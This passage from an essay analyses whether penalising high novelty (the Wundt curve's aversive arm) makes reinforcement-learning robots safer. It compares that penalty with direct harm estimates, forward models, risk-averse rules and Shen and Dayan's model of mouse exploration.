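The robot is cautious in the full sense, since it lowers its chance of harm from the first trip onward, without ever having been damaged. The caution comes from the curve, which would have the same effect if its arm ended at zero, because 0 is also less than 0.96.

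The robot would be safer still on gravel, where its chance of finishing undamaged is 82 percent, but the rising side of the curve keeps it away. If familiarity is the only sign of safety, a cautious agent should like the most familiar option best. SMiRL, a method that Sun and colleagues attribute to Berseth and colleagues, comes close to this. It estimates how often the agent has been in each state and pays a reward of

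r = log p(s)

where *p(s)* is the estimated probability of state *s*. With natural logarithms, a state that has taken up half of the agent's experience earns −0.69, and one that has taken up a hundredth earns −4.61. Agents trained in this way learned to keep their balance while walking, without any task reward. There is no hump, so boredom never drives the agent out of a stable position. Sun and colleagues note the drawback, which is that the method suits tasks where avoiding catastrophe is the main concern, and the agent may simply stay in the most predictable part of its world.

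### When the danger looks ordinary

Now suppose the gravel is safe, the meadow hides a deep ditch, and a harmless rubber track has replaced the bog. If the novelty values stay the same, so do the robot's interest values. It avoids the track (−0.50) and drives across the meadow (0.96) into the ditch. The hedonic function can't prevent this because its only input is novelty.

Whether a penalty for high novelty reduces damage therefore depends on how risk and novelty are related. The table gives the chance of damage on each robot's first choice in three imaginary worlds. In each world, the robot with the penalty chooses the moderately novel place, and the robot without it chooses the most novel one.

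| World | Familiar | Moderately novel | Strange | Damage with the arm | Damage without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange places are dangerous | 1% | 5% | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| Novelty and danger are unrelated | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderately novel places are dangerous | 1% | 30% | 5% | 30% | 5% |

Moderately novel things can be more dangerous than very novel ones. A poisonous mushroom that resembles an edible one is moderately novel to someone who knows only the edible kind. A plastic chair may be very novel to the same person but is harmless.

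Animals' fear of new things seems to work differently from this curve. Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026), in *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, argue that no stimulus is completely new to an animal, which immediately compares whatever it meets with past experience. On their account, neophobia combines innate fears, fears that spread from one bad experience to similar things, and learning that some feared things are harmless. An animal poisoned by food A may avoid food B because B resembles A. Its fear is therefore strongest toward things that closely resemble a known danger and weakens as the resemblance decreases. In a Wundt-curve agent, aversion grows as things become less like everything the agent knows, good or bad.

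Animals also have some evolved fears that need no bad experience, such as rat pups' fear of fox urine. Dorfman and colleagues point out that an animal that knows nothing about snakes is safer being wary of every long, slithering creature than of one venomous species. These fears respond to particular shapes and smells, though they look like caution toward the unknown. James's alligators fit this description too. They swam slowly toward a man sitting on the beach but fled whenever he moved. He was equally unfamiliar in both cases, so the movement must have frightened them.

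A designer could repair the curve by letting the agent learn when novelty is dangerous. Oudeyer and colleagues report a similar hypothesis from Gershman and Niv to explain why the same species may seek novelty in one experiment and avoid it in another. An animal may learn that new things tend to turn out badly in some situations and well in others. An agent could likewise keep a separate *Pmax* for each kind of place and raise it whenever something unfamiliar causes damage there. After one accident in a wetland, the robot would be wary of other strange wetlands, but not of strange buildings. Experience of harm would determine how far the aversive arm falls, but the robot's caution would still depend on that arm, and the moderately novel ditch would remain attractive.

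A separate estimate of harm accounts for the ditch more directly. Suppose the robot's reward is reduced by the chance of damage multiplied by its severity, and map data give the meadow a 30 percent chance of causing damage with a severity of 5 units. The reward for the meadow then falls by 1.5.

| Place | Expected harm | Total with the aversive arm | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and safe | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
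| Moderately novel and dangerous | 1.5 | −0.54 | −0.52 |
| Strange and harmless | 0 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

Both versions of the robot now avoid the meadow, entirely because of the harm estimate. The version with the penalty for high novelty stays on the gravel, while the version without it explores the rubber track and learns something. The penalty's only effect is to keep the robot off the rubber track, which is harmless.

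The best defense of the arm at this point is that harm estimates are least reliable for unfamiliar things. If the strange place were a bog that did not appear on the map, its expected harm would wrongly be zero, and only the robot with the arm would stay out of it. So unfamiliarity should probably count for something. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses it without making it a reward. A world model predicts what will happen next on the road, and the error *C* between its prediction and the actual outcome measures unfamiliarity. The error changes the level of fear at which a safety system steps in:

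τ = τmax − ρ(C) × (τmax − τmin)

Here *ρ* rescales the error relative to recent errors. If the threshold ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, it is 0.74 on a familiar road with *ρ* = 0.1 and 0.26 in a poorly understood situation with *ρ* = 0.9. A moderate fear of 0.5 would trigger an intervention only in the second case, and a fear of 0.1 would not trigger one in either. The car is therefore more cautious in poorly understood situations, but it needs some sign of danger before it acts. This preserves the sound part of the argument for the aversive arm without using the Wundt curve.

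### Whether the penalty comes in time

A reward normally follows an action. If the field robot learns by Q-learning and starts with an estimate of zero for every action, nothing discourages it from entering its first bog, because it receives the reward of −0.50 only once it is there. With a learning rate of 0.3, the estimate for that action then falls to −0.15, which helps only if the robot gets out. Ribeiro and colleagues' ghosts have the same problem. They can tell from a neighboring tile that an object is present, but they have to step onto its tile and inspect it to learn its properties and therefore how novel it is, which would be too late if the object were a land mine.

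The Spirograph agent avoided this problem because it could draw a pattern, judge it and discard it at no risk. Physical agents can sometimes also detect strangeness before any harm occurs. For example, a robot's camera may show unfamiliar ground several meters before the wheels touch it. Seeing that ground already brings a small penalty, and if the robot's estimate for turning back is above zero, it will choose that over the untried action of driving on. The aversive arm can then prevent damage even on a first visit, but it doesn't protect against a hazard that looks normal until contact, such as thin ice under snow.

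Otherwise the agent needs to predict how novel an action's result will be. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes a program by Oh and colleagues that does this. It uses a forward model to predict the state each action will lead to, then picks the action whose predicted state differs most from the last few visited. This slightly improved on standard exploration in some Atari games. The program looks only one step ahead, and it seeks novelty rather than limiting it. But a designer could pass the predicted novelty through a Wundt curve, so that the robot could reject the bog without entering it.

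The agent in *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) plans further ahead and includes the expected novelty of each place in its plans. With no other incentive to move, it covered almost the whole space and avoided places it had already visited. Without the novelty term, it made one move, reached a safe location and stayed there. Predicting novelty therefore led this agent to leave safety, because its plans favored novelty. When it also had preferences about where to be, it explored only preferred locations around the shortest path.

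A forward model is also least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where the agent most needs it. A robot that has driven only on level floors may predict more floor beyond the top of a staircase. If it predicts a novelty of 8 when the real value is 25, the predicted interest is 0.83, so the robot drives over the edge.

Using several models would help if they disagree. Say one predicts a novelty of 8 and another 25, and the robot considers them equally likely. Its average interest is

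½ × 0.83 + ½ × (−0.50) = 0.17

which is still more than the 0.04 it would get for a familiar corridor, so it goes on. An agent could instead judge each action by the average of its worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. The worst half of the outcomes here has an average of −0.50, and the robot stays in the corridor. The aversive arm contributes to this decision, since without it even the strange outcome would look attractive. But the arm alone was not enough, and the robot stops at the stairs only because its rule for combining predictions is pessimistic.

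### What a value below zero adds

In many agents, it makes no difference whether an interest value is negative or zero, because the agent only compares options with each other. If a designer adds 0.5 to every interest value, options at 0.04, 0.96 and −0.50 become 0.54, 1.46 and 0. None of them is negative any more, but their order is the same.

The same holds for whole policies in a task that never ends. If a constant *c* is added to every reward and *γ* is the discount factor, the value of every policy rises by

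c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

With *c* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.9, each policy gains 5 units, so the best policy stays the same. The learning process can still change if the agent starts with estimates of zero, as with Merrick's motionless crab robot. Raising the starting estimates by 5 units would remove that difference.

Ady and colleagues ran a similar test on a simulated agent that becomes curious about a particular place and travels there to satisfy that curiosity. In the original version, an aversive value drove the agent, in line with Loewenstein's view that people seek information mainly because lacking it is unpleasant. The researchers then replaced this with a positive value, which also changed the shape of the reward, but the agent's behavior hardly changed. It went through the same cycles and visited each place about as often. This agent has no Wundt curve, but the result shows that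 behavior that looks like an escape from discomfort can occur without a negative value.

A negative value does matter if the agent can stop, or can choose an option that the constant doesn't affect. The client in Zhang and Saunders's language game could reject every design whose interest was below zero. A robot that can switch itself off will do so when everything within reach has negative interest, but it would have no reason to if strange things scored 0 instead. This is probably the best argument for taking the sign seriously, since switching off in a completely strange environment would often be prudent.

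Penalizing high novelty can make an agent reckless when a fatal accident would end the penalties. Suppose a simulated robot can reach only strange places, each worth −0.50 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, continuing forever is worth −5. If a fatal fall ends the simulation and earns no reward itself, falling is worth 0, so the robot should learn to throw itself down the stairs. Adding 0.6 to every reward makes each step worth 0.1 and continuing forever worth 1, so the robot should learn to stay away from the stairs.

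The size of the penalty compared with other rewards matters more than its sign. Suppose a parcel worth 5 units lies in a strange room. With *Pmax* = 1.5, the robot loses half a unit by entering, so it fetches the parcel. With *Pmax* = 20, it loses 19 units, so it stays out. One could fairly attribute this restraint to the curve. Where strange rooms are often deadly, such a large penalty may be worth having.

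However, raising *Pmax* to 20 with the other parameters unchanged also moves the peak from a novelty of about 10.7 to about 9, and interest becomes negative at about 12.3 instead of 16.9. The robot will refuse many mildly unusual things, including an emergency exit it has never used. It will still choose the meadow with the ditch over the gravel path, because its interest at a novelty of 11 is 0.62.

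The agent's behavior depends on the difference between how it values familiar and unfamiliar options. Ribeiro and colleagues gave each ghost a personality value between −1 and 1, which they add for unknown tiles and subtract for known ones. In 30 one-minute runs without goals or objects, the ghost at −1 explored about 3 tiles on average, and the ghost at 1 explored about 22. An observer might well call the first ghost timid, but it stayed close to home because of its personality value, since the floor had no novel objects on it. It would stay just as close if home were dangerous.

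### Getting used to a hazard

Contact with an object makes it familiar, whether or not the contact is harmful. Suppose the field robot meets an electric fence with an initial novelty of 25, gets a damaging shock each time it touches the fence, and updates its self-organizing map with a learning rate of 0.3.

| Shocks so far | Novelty | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 17.5 | −0.15 |
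| 2 | 12.3 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 0.50 |

After two shocks, the fence is one of the most interesting things the robot has encountered, and only after several more would boredom keep it away. In Merrick and Maher's characters this protection would wear off, because Stanley's model restores a stimulus's novelty while it is absent, so a boring hazard becomes interesting again.

If something is harmless, however, avoiding it preserves the aversion. A robot that stays away from the rubber track won't get used to it unless it meets other things that lie between the track and the gravel.

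Animals also get used to new things, which is reasonable because repeated contact without harm is evidence of safety. This reasoning supports the curve only for harmless contacts, but the curve counts every contact. Dorfman and colleagues describe how animals lose a fear through extinction, an active form of learning that suppresses the fear response. The fear memory remains, and the fear can return. A painful contact has the opposite effect because the animal links the pain with whatever preceded it. To imitate this, an agent would have to record what each contact did to it.

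*Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) presents a model that keeps such a record and applies it to an experiment by Akiti and colleagues. In the experiment, 26 mice could freely explore a harmless, unfamiliar object near one corner of a familiar arena. At first, all the mice approached it cautiously, with their noses toward the object and their tails behind them. Twelve brave mice later approached with the tail exposed, visited the object intensively and then lost some of their interest. Five intermediate mice also became confident but kept exploring at a fairly steady level. The remaining nine, timid mice never approached confidently.

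In the model, a mouse weighs an exploration bonus against the danger of an imagined predator. The bonus drains while the mouse is at the object and refills while it is in the nest. A confident approach collects the bonus faster, but a mouse that the predator detects is then more likely to die. The mouse also believes that detection becomes more likely the longer it stays:

h = 1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃)…

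where *θ₂* is the chance of detection at the second step, *θ₃* the additional chance at the third if nothing has happened yet, and so on. With *θ₂* = 0.28 and *θ₃* = 0.3, for example, the chance of detection by the third step is 1 − 0.72 × 0.7, or about 50 percent.

Each visit without a predator lowers these estimates, and how quickly they fall depends on how firmly the mouse held them. Take two mice that both start with an estimate of 0.28 for the second step. One holds it as weakly as if it rested on a single earlier visit, and the other as firmly as if it rested on a hundred. After ten safe visits, the first mouse's estimate is

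0.28 × 1 / (1 + 10) = 0.03

and the second's is

0.28 × 100 / (100 + 10) = 0.25

The second mouse has learned very little, although nothing bad has happened to it. Shen and Dayan found that brave and timid mice differed mainly in their beliefs about danger. Their estimates of the danger at the second step were similar, at 0.22 for the brave mice and 0.28 for the timid ones. But the timid mice expected the danger to rise more steeply on longer visits, and their beliefs were harder to change.

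The timid mice therefore made only short visits, which told them little about the danger of long ones. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring. The mice resemble the robot that never learns that the rubber track is safe, except that their exploration bonus refills and brings them back for another short look. In the model, even the most timid mice would eventually become confident, though this might take a very long time. A designer could copy the refilling bonus by letting an agent's drive to explore build up while it stays away.

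The brave mice visited the object briefly at first, then frequently, then less often. A Wundt curve combined with habituation would produce much the same sequence, as the object went from too strange to interesting to boring. A single interest value explains less well how the mice approached. They went up to the object but stayed ready to flee, so they seem to have registered both its attraction and its danger. *Seizing opportunities*, a study of Goffin's cockatoos, likewise cites evidence that attraction to novelty and fear of it are separate responses and may depend on different genes. If a reward of 1 and a punishment of 1 cancel out, the agent's interest is 0, the same as if both had been 0. But an animal that is both attracted and afraid might creep forward and run back, like James's cattle, while an animal that is neither would ignore the object.

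Shen and Dayan also included risk aversion, using conditional value at risk, but their model fit the behavior equally well without it if each mouse had its own beliefs about the danger. The model did not fit if the mice shared the same beliefs and differed only in risk aversion. So in the best available model of wary exploration, caution depends on what an animal believes might happen to it. If the mice had met a predator, these beliefs would presumably have shifted toward greater danger, while an agent with only a Wundt curve would have kept getting used to the object.

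### Missing experiments with hazards

A limited search found no experiment in which a Wundt-curve agent faced a real or simulated hazard that could injure it. Merrick's village comes closest, but its monsters damaged only equipment.

A common test of neophobia could be adapted for such an experiment. *Seizing opportunities* describes how researchers compare the time an animal takes to feed beside an unfamiliar object with the time it takes when the object is absent. The food gives the animal a reason to approach in both cases. Without food, a long delay might mean only that the animal wasn't interested in exploring, a problem Dorfman and colleagues raise about tests in new environments.

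For a robot, the food could be a battery charger. Suppose charging gives a reward of 0.3 and the charger stands beside an object with a novelty of 25. A robot with *Pmax* = 1 is indifferent to the object and goes to charge. With *Pmax* = 1.5, the total reward is −0.2, so the robot stays away, but it would go if the reward for charging were 2. The test would distinguish indifference from aversion and show how much reward the robot will give up to avoid something strange.

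An experiment to test whether the avoidance protects the robot would also have to make some objects dangerous and count the robots damaged at first contact, before any could learn from an injury. It would need two versions, one where the strangest objects are dangerous and one where the moderately novel ones are, because a robot with the novelty penalty should do better than one without it in the first version and worse in the second. Adding a third robot that estimates harm directly and has no novelty penalty would show whether the penalty offers any protection that the estimate does not.
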